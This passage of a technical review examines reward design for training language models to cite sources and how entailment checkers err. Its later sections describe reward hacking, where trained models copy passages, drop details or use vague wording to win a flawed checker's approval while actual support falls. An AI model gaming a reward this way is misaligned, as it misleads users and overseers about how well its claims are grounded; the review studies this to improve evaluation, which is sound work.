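Wu and colleagues trained a model on real preference labels, but its answers had no citations. They gave T5-large, a small model even in 2023, questions from ASQA along with passages known to contain the answers. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers written by people, then had annotators judge its answers to another 2,800 questions in two ways.

For the fine-grained rewards, annotators read one answer per question and marked irrelevant or repetitive parts, facts that were wrong or that the passages didn't confirm, and missing information. For the preference reward, the same group of annotators compared four answers to each question in all six possible pairs. Each task took about six minutes and cost $1.65 per question.

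The judgement on facts is the part of the experiment closest to citation training, because it resembles citation recall, except that the annotator could use any of the passages. Annotators found fewer unsupported facts in the trained fine-grained version's answers than in the trained preference version's. Training also reduced unsupported facts in the preference version's answers, but it increased irrelevant and repetitive text.

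The annotators also compared the two versions directly on 200 test questions.

| Judgement | Fine-grained version better | Tie | Preference version better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 19.5% | 71.0% | 9.5% |
| Overall quality | 30.5% | 45.0% | 24.5% |

The result for completeness is fairly clear. For overall quality, the percentages amount to 61 wins against 49. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 29 percent of the time, so the evidence for an overall advantage is weak. Even so, the preference version didn't win more often, although it had trained on this kind of judgement.

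The evaluation may have favoured the fine-grained version in another way. The test annotators came from the same group that had labelled the training data, and they followed the same instructions for marking errors, so they were looking for the faults that the fine-grained reward models had learned to detect. New readers without those instructions might care about other things.

The accuracy of the reward models is stronger evidence. The preference model correctly predicted which of two answers people preferred only 57.2 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. The completeness model picked the more complete answer 70.9 percent of the time, though its test pairs differed in the amount of missing information, which may have made them easier to judge. Even so, the preference model's low accuracy makes it a poor guide for training. Annotators also agreed with each other more often on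 specific errors than on overall preferences.

Separate rewards also made the model easier to adjust. Raising the weight on relevance from 0.2 to 0.4 shortened the average answer from 110 to 75 tokens, but the share of sentences the factual reward model accepted fell from 86 to 76 percent because the model relied less on the passages. When Wu and colleagues removed the relevance reward, the answers grew to 179 tokens and the model copied large parts of the passages. With a single preference score, developers would have to collect new labels or add another reward to make such adjustments.

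The experiment still doesn't isolate the effect of separate scores, because Wu and colleagues didn't train a version that received the sum of the three scores at the end of the answer.

### Preference pairs that differ in their citations

Training on preferences can improve citations substantially if the two answers in each pair differ clearly in citation quality. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models*, describe a method called FRONT that uses such pairs. (The first author is a different Huang.)

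ChatGPT answered questions from Google users, with citations. It then discarded uninformative answers, and a classifier trained on human judgements of citation support discarded poorly supported ones, which left about 8,000. In the first training stage, LLaMA-2 learned to copy out supporting quotations and then write an answer based on them. The second stage used direct preference optimization on pairs of answers that followed the same quotations. ChatGPT's answer was treated as the preferred one and a weaker model's as the rejected one, without any person comparing them.

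The table shows what each stage contributed for LLaMA-2-7B. The QAMPARI correctness figure is answer recall.

| Training | ASQA correctness | ASQA citation F1 | ELI5 correctness | ELI5 citation F1 | QAMPARI correctness | QAMPARI citation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cited answers only | 40.32 | 65.61 | 9.63 | 41.15 | 12.86 | 21.35 |
| Quotations first | 38.99 | 67.44 | 10.04 | 46.17 | 12.18 | 22.54 |
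| Quotations, then preference pairs | 40.84 | 73.59 | 9.18 | 56.92 | 11.50 | 24.79 |

The preference stage produced most of the citation improvement on every dataset, although each pair had only one overall label. The two answers in a pair differed far more than is typical in preference data. With prompting alone, LLaMA-2-7B had a citation F1 of 17.6 on ASQA, while ChatGPT reached 71.2. But the answers also differed in style and general competence, so the model may have learned to cite better by imitating ChatGPT more closely in every respect. Correctness fell slightly on ELI5 and QAMPARI.

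TRUE judged the citations but wasn't used to choose the training data, so the result is less open to the objection that the model had learned TRUE's mistakes. Human annotators rated only the quotations, not whether the citations in the finished answers supported the sentences. They found that 86 to 94 percent of the quotations were genuine, depending on the question set, and gave them average helpfulness scores of 3.6 to 4.0 out of 5.

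Song, Sim and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*, brought separate scores into the choice of pairs. Their method, Trust-Align, also teaches a model to refuse when the passages don't contain an answer. GPT-4 wrote the preferred answers from the expected claims and their sources. The rejected answers came from a fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, and the researchers ranked them by severity. For a question that the model rightly tried to answer, the severity was

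severity = 0.34 · (1 − citation precision) + 0.26 · (1 − citation recall) + 0.40 · (1 − correctness).

An answer with a precision and recall of 0.5 and a correctness of 0.25 has a severity of 0.17 + 0.13 + 0.30 = 0.60. With perfect citations, its severity would be 0.30 and it would be less likely to enter the training set. A wrong refusal, or an answer where the model should have refused, counted 0.50. Song and colleagues kept the worse half of the rejected answers, which left about 19,000 pairs, and trained on them with direct preference optimization. This training used only the two answers in each pair and a label marking which was better, not the three scores.

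Song and colleagues tested nine models on ASQA, QAMPARI and ELI5. In 25 of the 27 combinations of model and dataset, citation F1 was higher than after ordinary fine-tuning alone. For LLaMA-3-8B, a model from 2024, citation F1 rose from 81.0 to 88.3 on ASQA and from 46.9 to 50.2 on ELI5. The effect on correctness was mixed.

They also trained LLaMA-2-7B without certain kinds of preference pairs. Without the pairs chosen for citation faults, citation F1 fell from 83.9 to 81.5 on ASQA and from 48.4 to 42.8 on ELI5. Without the pairs chosen for incorrect answers, it fell further, to 81.2 and 38.3. A rejected answer can have several faults, and an overall label doesn't identify which ones mattered, so choosing pairs by separate scores evidently doesn't limit their effects to the faults they were chosen for.

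In another comparison, GPT-4 created the pairs by finding and correcting errors, without the severity formula. Citation F1 was 78.5 on ASQA and 42.4 on ELI5, about six points lower on both than with the formula. This is some evidence that automatic scores work better than a language model's general criticism. However, the formula contains the same citation measures that Song and colleagues used to grade the results with an NLI model, so the comparison favored pairs selected by the formula.

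Refusals make the comparison between Trust-Align and FRONT harder to interpret. Song and colleagues trained LLaMA-3-8B with each method and report a citation F1 on ASQA of 88.3 for Trust-Align and 66.1 for FRONT. But the Trust-Align model answered only 56 percent of the questions, while the FRONT model answered 99 percent. A model can get a high citation score by answering only the questions that are easy to cite well. With prompting alone, LLaMA-3-8B had a citation F1 of 86.5 but answered only 1.5 percent of the questions.

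### Rewards for finding and correcting faults

*FineRef* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave separate rewards to different steps of the writing. The model writes a cited answer, labels each citation as correct, mismatched or irrelevant, and then writes a corrected answer. A mismatched citation doesn't support its sentence, while an irrelevant one supports the sentence but has nothing to do with the question. ALCE's citation scores wouldn't detect an irrelevant citation.

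The model first learned this routine from examples. A checker called AlignScore identified mismatches, a ranking model identified irrelevant citations, and GPT-4o wrote the corrections. Reinforcement learning then used these rewards:

- The labels earned the share of citations classified correctly minus the share classified wrongly.
- The corrected answer earned +1 if its citation F1 was at least 0.8 and its correctness at least 0.45, and −1 otherwise. The first attempt had slightly lower thresholds.
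- The correction earned another +1 if it was at least as good as the first attempt on both scores, and −1 otherwise.

A corrected answer must meet the thresholds for both citation F1 and correctness, so one with a citation F1 of 0.95 and a correctness of 0.40 earns −1 for quality, the same as an answer that fails on both. The reward for improvement still encourages a model that falls short of the thresholds to correct its answer.

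Peng and colleagues removed parts of the method in turn and tested each version on ASQA with Mistral-Orca-7B.

| Version | Correctness | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 43.4 | 85.2 |
| No reward for improvement | 42.0 | 81.6 |
| No reinforcement learning | 40.8 | 80.6 |
| GPT-4's verdict on the whole attempt instead of a label for each citation | 40.2 | 81.1 |
| No labelling of citations | 38.2 | 79.4 |

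Reinforcement learning improved both scores, by 2.6 and 4.6 points. This supports rewarding both answer quality and citation quality, but Peng and colleagues didn't compare this approach with a single overall reward. The version with GPT-4's verdict comes closest to a test of detailed against overall feedback. It scored 3.2 points lower on correctness and 4.1 points lower on citation F1. However, it changed both the judge and the level of detail, so GPT-4's mistakes could explain some of the drop.

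The full method also did better than CaLF, an earlier method that repeatedly fine-tunes a model on its own answers that pass a checker. With Mistral-Orca-7B, citation F1 on ASQA was 84.9 for FineRef and 81.5 for CaLF, averaged over three runs, and correctness was 43.1 and 41.7, respectively. Some of FineRef's advantage comes from a second attempt at every question. Its first attempts scored 77.4 on citation F1 and 38.6 on correctness, both lower than CaLF's scores.

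A T5-based NLI model graded the citations. It differs in design and training data from AlignScore, which supplied the training signal. Two people checked the automatic labels on 400 test examples and found more than 90 percent of them accurate, but the comparison between methods still relies on automatic scores.

The study appeared in 2026, but both of its base models date from 2023. Newer systems may gain less from a separate citation reward, which made little difference to DR Tulu.

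### The missing experiment

To find out whether separate rewards are better than an overall preference label, researchers would have to change one choice at a time. They could train four versions of a current model on the same questions:

1. The reward comes from people's overall preferences and arrives at the end of the answer.
2. People score answer quality, citation recall and citation precision separately, and the model receives the sum at the end.
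3. An entailment checker replaces people for the two citation scores, and everything else stays the same.
4. The checker's verdicts go to the individual sentences and citations instead of the end of the answer.

Comparing the first two versions would show the value of measuring citations separately. Comparing the second with the third would show how much harm the checker's errors do, and comparing the third with the fourth would show what placement adds. Huang and colleagues tested something close to the last comparison, and Wu and colleagues compared the first version with one that changed both the measure and the placement.

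The judges should be people who didn't label the training data and don't know which version wrote each answer, and they should open the cited sources. They should also rate the answers with the citations removed, since a model can improve its citation scores by saying less. If 45 percent of comparisons were ties again and the rest split as unevenly as in Wu and colleagues' test of overall quality, the test would need about 1,200 questions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level.

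## Where entailment checkers go wrong

Entailment checkers make more mistakes on some kinds of sentences and passages than on others, so a citation reward based on their outputs favours certain ways of writing for reasons unrelated to whether the cited passage supports the claim. These biases exist before any model is trained against the checker.

### Similar wording

A passage that supports a sentence usually shares its topic and many of its words. A checker can therefore get most easy cases right by measuring similarity, but it may then accept a passage that merely resembles the sentence. *Towards Fine-Grained Citation Evaluation in Generated Text* (Zhang, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with TRUE, the checker in ALCE. The sentence lists treatments for carpal tunnel syndrome, including wrist splinting, and the cited text is similar in meaning but doesn't mention splinting.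 A human annotator found no support, but TRUE gave the pair an intermediate score.

Zhang and colleagues compared checkers on 12,681 pairs, each consisting of a sentence and a web page it cited. The pairs came from the study of search products by Liu, Zhang and Liang, whose annotators graded the support as full, partial or none. TRUE had an area under the ROC curve of 92.6 for distinguishing full support from none. BARTScore, which measures how probable the sentence is under a summarisation model given the source, reached 87.4, so a high score on such clear-cut pairs is weak evidence that a checker tests entailment.

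The comparison doesn't measure how much TRUE relies on shared words, though TRUE's training data included PAWS, a dataset that should reduce this reliance. Any remaining reliance favours sentences that keep the source's wording over equally faithful paraphrases. It also makes a copied sentence with one added unsupported detail more likely to pass.

### Cues in the sentence alone

A checker may also judge a sentence partly by its wording, regardless of the passage. *MiniCheck* (2024), a paper on small fact-checking models, notes that human-written entailment datasets are known to contain artefacts, which are accidental patterns that reveal the label. For example, if people asked to write false sentences often used words such as "never" and "nobody", a model trained on those sentences could learn to associate those words with false sentences. It might then reject "The ship never reached New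 York" even when the passage reads "The ship sank in 1912 and never reached New York."

None of the comparisons discussed here measures the size of this effect in citation checkers. Developers could measure it by pairing sentences with random passages. The checker should reject almost all of these pairs, so if some kinds of sentences still passed more often than others, it would be responding to the sentences themselves. Plain, positive and general statements would probably pass more often.

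### Numbers, dates and negation

Changing one figure or adding "not" can reverse the correct verdict even though nearly all the words stay the same. *AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) examined 321 wrong verdicts by GPT-3.5, which had explained its reasoning step by step. In 66 percent of them, the model had overlooked a detail, such as a number, date, name or event, or failed to make a proper inference from the evidence. In one case the evidence described a party leader who "fell out of favor with the regime", and GPT-3.5 accepted the claim that he had become a traitor.

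Checking a date can also require arithmetic. One benchmark claim was that Ireland last qualified for the World Cup in 2002. According to the evidence, an appearance in 2026 would come 24 years after Ireland's last one. GPT-3.5 rejected the claim, with the explanation that Ireland had been absent since 1994. Li and colleagues thought the evidence was insufficient, so they classified the human label as doubtful. But 2026 minus 24 is 2002, so the human label seems right. Errors with numerical operations, misunderstandings of the task and gaps in common knowledge together made up only about 7 percent of the cases.

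These shares describe GPT-3.5, and TRUE may make a different mix of errors. TRUE does sometimes reject correct figures, such as the "533 patients" in *TracSum*. If a checker both misses wrong figures and rejects right ones, "several hundred patients took part" is safer for a model to write than the exact number, because it gives the checker less to reject.

It is harder to assess how well checkers handle negation. A checker should not count the passage "The trial found no evidence that the drug shortens hospital stays" as support for the sentence "The trial found that the drug shortens hospital stays." TRUE's training on VitaminC should help with such pairs, but contradictions are rare in LLM-AggreFact, the benchmark that *MiniCheck* introduced, so a good score there is little evidence that a checker handles them well.

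### Long sources and scattered facts

Most of the checkers Zhang and colleagues tested accept at most 512 tokens, while a cited web page can be thousands of words long. ALCE's 100-word passages largely avoid this problem, but Schreieder and colleagues found that 43 percent of the studies in their survey cited whole documents. If a program cuts off the end of a long source, the checker doesn't receive the evidence for a sentence based on the final paragraph. When several passages are combined into one premise, the last ones are cut first, so the verdict can depend on their order.

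Zhang and colleagues avoided truncation by dividing each page into chunks of at most 150 words, but this can separate facts that are needed to support the same sentence. Suppose a page on a museum gives its opening date, 1902, at the top and its closing date, 1974, near the end. The sentence "The museum operated from 1902 to 1974" is correct, but no single chunk supports it.

Chunking can also let unsupported sentences through. *MiniCheck* treats a sentence as supported if at least one of its documents supports it, and a developer could apply the same rule to chunks. If a page with no support has 20 chunks and the checker wrongly accepts each with a probability of 0.02, the chance that at least one passes is

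1 − (1 − 0.02)²⁰ ≈ 0.33,

assuming that the errors are independent. A model could then gain by citing longer pages.

Even a short source can require the checker to combine sentences. *MiniCheck* uses a broadcast transcript as an example. One speaker says airlines will call both weather and labor problems beyond their control. Another speaker, Trippler, replies that he understands about the weather but thinks labor is within their control. A generated summary states that experts disagree with the airlines on both points. To catch the error, a checker has to split the summary into separate facts and connect Trippler's reply to the earlier remark.

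The right training data helps a great deal with this. Flan-T5 large, a model with 770 million parameters, averaged 61.4 percent balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact after training on 163,000 examples from Adversarial NLI. MiniCheck-FT5, the same model trained on 21,000 of those examples and 14,000 synthetic ones, averaged 74.7 percent. Many of the synthetic examples required the model to combine facts from several sentences. Balanced accuracy is the average of a checker's accuracy on supported and unsupported sentences, so guessing would score 50 percent.

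The tests barely cover inference across several passages. *MiniCheck* assumes that a single document can support each claim, and only about 2 percent of the statements in Zhang and colleagues' data needed more than one citation for full support. In the *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, both the human assessors and the language model judge only the first passage that each sentence cites. Checkers that are poor at combining evidence give higher scores to sentences that restate a single passage. A model trained with such a checker risks losing reward when it writes a sentence that compares two studies, even though that sentence may be more useful to the reader.

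### Sentences that need their context

TRUE checks a claim without the question or the rest of the answer, so it lacks the context that would show what a pronoun refers to. For *MiniCheck*, GPT-4 rewrote claims in seven datasets so that each could stand alone, changing between 11 and 57 percent of the claims, depending on the dataset.

None of eight checkers became more accurate on average with the rewritten claims, and some did slightly worse. *MiniCheck* suggests that models guess fairly well what a sentence refers to, especially when the sentence and source share a context. But a wrong guess can hide an error. Suppose an answer reads "*Alien* opened in 1979. It won the Academy Award for Best Picture", and the second sentence cites a passage on *Kramer vs. Kramer*, which did win. A checker that takes "it" to mean the film in the passage will accept the false claim that *Alien* won.

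Missing context in the source can also make a checker score a supported sentence too low. In another of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the sentence says that some people think sports should allow performance-enhancing drugs. The cited text argues that child athletes should be allowed "to take the same drugs" as others, but the extract doesn't name the drugs. The annotator judged the sentence fully supported, but TRUE gave a probability of only 0.055.

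Giving the checker more text doesn't reliably fix this. When Li and colleagues added the question or the full answer to GPT-3.5's input, its scores stayed the same or fell. It sometimes rejected a supported claim because the evidence didn't answer the question. Depending on the checker, the bias may favour answers that repeat full names in every sentence or ones that use vague pronouns.

### Partial support

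Zhang and colleagues give the example of a sentence that says Macquarie Island is the most humid place in Australia and lies in the Southern Ocean off the coast of Tasmania. The source supports the claim about humidity but not the one about location, and ALCE's yes-or-no verdicts can't represent this partial support.

About 11 percent of the pairs in their data had partial support. They scored each pair by the probability TRUE assigned to its positive output, rather than by its yes-or-no answer. The area under the ROC curve was 92.6 for distinguishing full support from none, 82.3 for full from partial, and 73.9 for partial from none. TRUE therefore ranked a partly supported pair above an unsupported one only about three times in four. BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning, did better on that last comparison, at 78.7.

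TRUE's probabilities can't simply be read as degrees of support. It gave 0.0004 to the claim "Love leads to growth while being in love is about ownership", although the source supported the part about growth. But it gave a mid-range score to the unrelated treatments for carpal tunnel syndrome.

ALCE's strict rule favours short sentences with one fact each, but a checker that misses part of a sentence favours long ones. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) found in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* that GPT-4o sometimes overlooked information at the end of a sentence and marked the whole sentence as fully supported. An unsupported clause may be more likely to pass at the end of a long sentence than as a sentence of its own.

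### Specialist subjects and other languages

Checking a claim against a specialist text often requires knowledge that isn't in the passage. If a source calls a drug "contraindicated in renal impairment", a checker needs medical vocabulary to accept "People with kidney disease shouldn't take it." A weak checker would score an answer higher if it kept the jargon, even if the reader had asked for a simple explanation.

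None of the 18 checkers in *MiniCheck* exceeded a balanced accuracy of 60.0 percent on ExpertQA, a set of questions written by specialists, and TRUE scored 55.6. The highest ExpertQA score in *AttributionBench*, a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts) of 61.8, came from a model trained on that benchmark's own data. Since even training helped so little, some of the difficulty may lie in the human labels or in evidence missing from the extracts.

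Little is known about how well checkers work in languages other than English. The MiniCheck models were trained only on English, and their developers knew of no human-labelled data for testing them on model-written text in other languages. A checker that handles French poorly might accept "il faillit perdre la bataille" as support for "He lost the battle", although the French says that he nearly lost it. The *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026) describes systems that write a report in one language from documents in several. If the checker works best in English, a citation reward could teach such a system to prefer English sources.

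### How the checkers compare

The table gives average scores from three comparisons published in 2024. The checkers were not trained on the benchmarks themselves, and the measure differs between rows.

| Test | Measure | TRUE | Other systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | area under the ROC curve, three pairings of support levels | 82.9 | BERTScore 82.1, AlignScore 80.7, GPT-3.5 55.4 |
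| *AttributionBench*, four datasets | macro-F1 | 72.2 | FLAN-UL2 73.6, GPT-4 73.3 |
| *AttributionBench*, three further datasets | macro-F1 | 80.5 | FLAN-UL2 81.3, GPT-4 78.9 |
| LLM-AggreFact, ten datasets | balanced accuracy | 61.0 | GPT-4 75.3, MiniCheck-FT5 74.7, AlignScore 70.4 |

TRUE ranked first in one comparison, near the top in another, and last of 18 in LLM-AggreFact, partly because the texts differed. LLM-AggreFact includes summaries of news articles and meetings, and TRUE was close to guessing on two sets of news summaries, scoring 52.3 and 54.6 percent. It scored 87.2 percent on REVEAL, another of LLM-AggreFact's ten datasets.

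A checker's score also depends on how the test data was prepared. TRUE scored 80.4 on the LFQA dataset in *AttributionBench* but 61.8 on LFQA in LLM-AggreFact. The benchmarks use slightly different measures, but that can't account for a gap of almost 19 points, because *AttributionBench* has equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims, so its scores should be close to the balanced accuracy that LLM-AggreFact reports. The gap more likely comes from how each benchmark selected examples and evidence. To know how well a checker would work as a reward, developers therefore need to test it on the passages and answers it will score.

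Averages also don't show whether a checker more often accepts unsupported claims or rejects supported ones. Li and colleagues report each checker's mistakes of both kinds as shares of all the claims in a dataset. Half of the claims are supported, so doubling these shares gives the error rates in the next table. GPT-4 reasoned step by step before answering.

| Dataset | TRUE accepts unsupported | TRUE rejects supported | GPT-4 accepts unsupported | GPT-4 rejects supported |
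|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpertQA | 36% | 55% | 53% | 28% |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 32% | 31% | 39% | 17% |
| AttributedQA | 16% | 14% | 20% | 16% |
| LFQA | 2% | 36% | 30% | 10% |
| BEGIN | 10% | 17% | 37% | 7% |
| AttrEval-GenSearch | 5% | 41% | 16% | 17% |
| HAGRID | 29% | 14% | 37% | 10% |

GPT-4 accepted more unsupported claims than TRUE on every dataset, and on six of the seven it rejected fewer supported ones. Replacing TRUE with a language model may therefore change the kind of errors but leave their total about the same. TRUE's false rejections on LFQA would penalize many sound citations, whereas GPT-4's leniency would reward more bad ones. Stricter prompts for GPT-3.5 also mostly exchanged one kind of error for the other and improved the overall score only slightly.

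A judge may also treat text from its own model family differently. *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (2023) found that GPT-4 was about 85 percent accurate at judging citations in answers from New Bing, but warns that the result could have been distorted because New Bing also ran on GPT-4. Li and colleagues used the same answers under the name AttrEval-GenSearch. GPT-4 scored 83.3 on them, its best result across seven datasets, but FLAN-UL2, an open model, scored 87.7, so the answers may simply have been easy to check.

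### When people disagree with the checker

All these scores treat the human label as correct. Thakur and colleagues tested that assumption in the 2024 TREC evaluation, which covered answers from 45 submitted systems. GPT-4o and human assessors from NIST each graded how well the first passage cited by each sentence supported it. On the 6,742 sentence-passage pairs that people graded without seeing GPT-4o's verdict, their grades matched GPT-4o's 56 percent of the time. The totals for each grade imply a Cohen's kappa of about 0.33, well below ALCE's agreement with its annotators, although three grades leave more room for disagreement than two.

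GPT-4o again graded more leniently than the assessors. It found no support in 18 percent of the pairs, compared with 35 percent for the assessors, and it chose partial support much more often. For another 4,165 pairs, the assessors saw GPT-4o's grade before choosing their own, and agreement rose to 72 percent. They may have caught some of their own mistakes or deferred to the model. GPT-4o and the assessors still ranked the systems similarly, with a Kendall's tau above 0.79 (1 would mean the same order).

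Thakur and colleagues then had another person grade 537 of the disputed pairs. On the pairs originally graded without GPT-4o's help, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51 percent of the time and with the original assessor only 31 percent. Some assessors had missed support in the middle or at the end of a passage. Others had apparently relied on memory, including one who accepted a sentence about Taylor Swift dating Harry Styles that the passage didn't support. The check used one person and covered only disputed pairs, so it doesn't measure GPT-4o's overall accuracy, but it suggests that some apparent checker errors are human errors.

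Li and colleagues also attributed 26.8 percent of GPT-3.5's apparent errors to differences in what the annotators and the model could read. The annotators had often seen the whole web page and the earlier claims, while the model had only an extract.

These tests used GPT-4o and older models, and newer judges may make fewer mistakes. However, inconsistent human labels limit how precisely any test can measure an improvement.

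### Support, truth and source quality

Even a perfect entailment checker would not measure the quality of the source. *CiteEval* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a claim about inertia that cites a science-fiction film script. The script supports the claim, but a physics book would be a better source. The checker can't compare the two because it receives only the passages the answer cites.

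A supported sentence can also be out of date. A passage from 2015 supports the sentence "The United Kingdom is a member of the European Union", which was true then but is false now. If a model instead says that the country is no longer a member and cites the same passage, the checker should reject that sentence even though it is true. A reward based on such verdicts favours agreement with the retrieved text, even when the text is outdated.

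Support also doesn't show that the model used the source. Schreieder and colleagues found that in 18 percent of the approaches that drew on outside evidence, the system looked for sources after writing the answer. A citation found this way may help a reader verify the claim, but it doesn't show where the model got the claim.

Some sentences don't need a retrieved source. Xu and colleagues had people trace where the statements in 1,200 answers from GPT-4o, Llama 3 and smaller versions of both came from. About 13 percent of the statements came from the question, from earlier statements in the answer, or from the model's own knowledge. One was a calculation of the calories in an Oreo without its filling. ALCE's citation recall would count it as unsupported unless a passage contained the result, which discourages conclusions that the passages don't state.

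The annotators then decided which citations to keep, remove or add. In 11.3 percent of these decisions they added missing evidence, and in 6.9 percent they removed a misleading citation, both of which correct failures of support. In another 6.7 percent they added a more credible source, which a support check would not have required. They also rated each statement's citations from 1 to 5 and agreed well with one another (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.774, where 1 is perfect).

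TRUE's recall verdicts correlated only 0.41 with these ratings. That figure reflects both errors and a difference in scope, since the ratings also took credibility and redundancy into account. A recall measure based on GPT-4o reached 0.61, so at least some of TRUE's shortfall probably comes from its mistakes about support. CiteEval-Auto, which uses the question, the whole answer and all the retrieved passages, reached 0.73. Xu and colleagues had developed it on 200 other answers rated by the same criteria, an advantage the older measures lacked.

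## What happens when a model is trained against the checker's errors

A checker becomes less informative once developers select text for its approval, even if its error rates stay fixed. The agreement ALCE reports between the checker TRUE and human annotators implies that TRUE accepts about 87 percent of supported sentences and 18 percent of unsupported ones. Suppose a model answers hard questions in 1,000 sentences, and the cited passages support only 200 of them. TRUE would accept 174 of those 200 and 144 of the other 800, so 83 percent of its verdicts would be right. But if developers keep only the 318 accepted sentences, just 55 percent of those are supported. TRUE would still rate all 318 as supported, so running it again wouldn't find the 144 unsupported ones.

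### Choosing the best of four answers

Gao and colleagues' best-of-four experiment shows the effect on real text. A program used TRUE to choose among ChatGPT's answers, and annotators judged a sample of answers with and without this selection. All figures are percentages.

| Measure | ALCE, before and after selection | Annotators, before and after selection |
|---|---|---|
| ASQA citation recall | 75.3 → 83.9 | 74.7 → 79.3 |
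| ASQA citation precision | 74.4 → 80.8 | 76.6 → 81.9 |
| ELI5 citation recall | 52.8 → 63.0 | 50.8 → 59.7 |
| ELI5 citation precision | 50.4 → 60.6 | 52.4 → 60.6 |

The citations improved, but less than the automatic scores indicate. The annotators confirmed 4.6 of the 8.6 points gained in recall on ASQA, and 8.9 of the 10.2 points on ELI5.

ChatGPT wasn't trained during this experiment, so the overstatement can occur without a model that has learned to exploit the checker. Some answers won because TRUE happened to make a mistake in their favour, and some sound answers lost. If the program had chosen sentences one at a time, the error rates above would predict that people confirm 60 to 70 percent of the rise in recall. The observed shares were 53 percent on ASQA and 87 percent on ELI5, but with a sample of only 100 examples, chance could explain the difference between them.

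### Repeating the selection

Training repeats this selection. The model learns from answers that the checker accepted and writes more like them, and the checker then selects from those. The outcome depends on whether the checker's errors are random or recur with a particular kind of sentence.

This example uses the same checker and the same model, 20 percent of whose sentences are supported. In each round, developers fine-tune the model on the accepted sentences, and the model then produces each kind of sentence in exactly the proportion found among them. In the first case, the checker wrongly accepts unsupported sentences at random. In the second, an eighth of the unsupported sentences share a feature that the checker always accepts, such as a familiar job title that the passage doesn't mention, and the checker accepts about 6 percent of the rest. Before training, the checker accepts 18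 percent of unsupported sentences in both cases, so a test on ordinary text would give the same result for both.

| Rounds of training | Random errors: accepted | Random errors: supported | Recurring errors: accepted | Recurring errors: supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | 20% | 32% | 20% |
| 1 | 56% | 55% | 80% | 55% |
| 2 | 77% | 85% | 91% | 60% |
| 5 | 87% | over 99% | 94% | 50% |
| 10 | 87% | over 99% | 96% | 33% |

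Random checker errors do little harm, because an unsupported sentence that passes once will probably fail in a later round. When the checker repeats the same errors, actual citation support rises at first, as training removes the faults the checker can detect. It then falls, because training favors an unsupported sentence that always passes over a supported one that passes 87 percent of the time. The checker's acceptance rate keeps rising even as support falls, so it can't be used to decide when to stop training.

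Real training is not as simple as this calculation, but researchers have seen the same pattern and call it over-optimisation. Reward hacking is a broader term for any way of raising a reward without doing what the developers wanted. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes a case in which one model repeatedly revised its text in response to another model's evaluation. The scores kept rising while the true quality fell, even though neither model's parameters changed.

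In the example with recurring errors, the ideal KL penalty would keep the model near its state after two rounds, but developers wouldn't know that from the checker's scores.

### Summaries trained with an entailment reward

Roit and colleagues had people check the results of training with an entailment reward, though on summaries without citations. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret and colleagues, 2023), an 11-billion-parameter T5 model learned to summarise BBC articles in one sentence. The checker was the original TRUE model, trained on Adversarial NLI. The reward for each token was

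(1 − α) · entailment + α · log(P_start / P_now),

where the entailment term is the logarithm of the checker's probability that the article supports the summary. This term applies only to the last token. The other term is the KL penalty described earlier.

The researchers trained one version with α = 0.1 and another with α = 0.2, and also sampled more randomly for the first. Three people rated each of 100 summaries from each version.

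| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | α = 0.1 | α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker finds the summary supported | 63.9% | 94.7% | 83.2% |
| People find it supported | 27.3% | 56.6% | 39.0% |
| People find that it covers the main point | 61.6% | 78.0% | 70.6% |
| People find it concise | 35.0% | 61.0% | 45.3% |
| Average length in tokens | 21.7 | 17.7 | 20.1 |

With the weaker penalty, the checker's score and the human score both rose by about 30 points, so the improvement was real. The summaries also improved in other respects. But after training, the checker rejected only about 5 percent of the summaries, while people still found fault in 43 percent of their ratings. This gap was almost as wide before training, and part of it comes from different standards, since the raters were told to reject a summary for any slight deviation.

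By majority vote, 39 of the 100 summaries still contained something that the article didn't support. In 28 of them, the fault was a small addition, usually a name, number, place or role. One summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, although the article never gave his job. The checker had accepted most of these additions, possibly because it relied on memorised facts. The reward can't train the model to leave out details that the checker accepts.

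The model often avoided errors by giving less detail. Roit and colleagues examined 60 cases in which the checker's verdict changed during training with the stronger penalty, mostly from unsupported to supported. In 27 cases the new summary dropped a detail, and in 13 it used a broader description. For example, "landed in Florida" became "returned to Earth" in a summary about two astronauts. Copying increased only slightly, with a measure close to the average length of copied passages rising from 0.79 to 0.98.

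Such a change can make the summary more accurate, and at this scale the raters preferred the results. A much smaller model, with 220 million parameters, went further and cut its summaries to about half the length of the reference summaries. Under the same settings, the larger models' summaries changed only slightly in length.

### Copying and saying less

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) later found much stronger effects in long answers. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, they trained four open models to answer questions from retrieved passages. The reward was the share of an answer's sentences that an automatic checker judged the passages to support. This resembles citation recall, except that the checker used all the retrieved passages instead of only the cited ones.

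Copying raises this reward even when the checker makes no mistakes. In one dataset with human labels, people found that the passages failed to support 12.2 percent of the sentences that models had written themselves, compared with 1.9 percent of copied sentences. If ρ is the share of sentences that the model copies, the reward is

R = s_own + ρ · (s_copied − s_own),

where s_own and s_copied are the rates of support for the two kinds of sentence. With the human figures, an answer with 20 percent copied sentences would earn 0.90 on average. Copying 80 percent would raise this to 0.96, although the model's own sentences would be no more reliable than before.

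The next table gives results for one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, on ASQA. An empty sentence is one that the checker would accept from the question alone, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. All figures except length are percentages.

| Training | Reward | Correctness | Length in words | Words copied | Refusals | Empty sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
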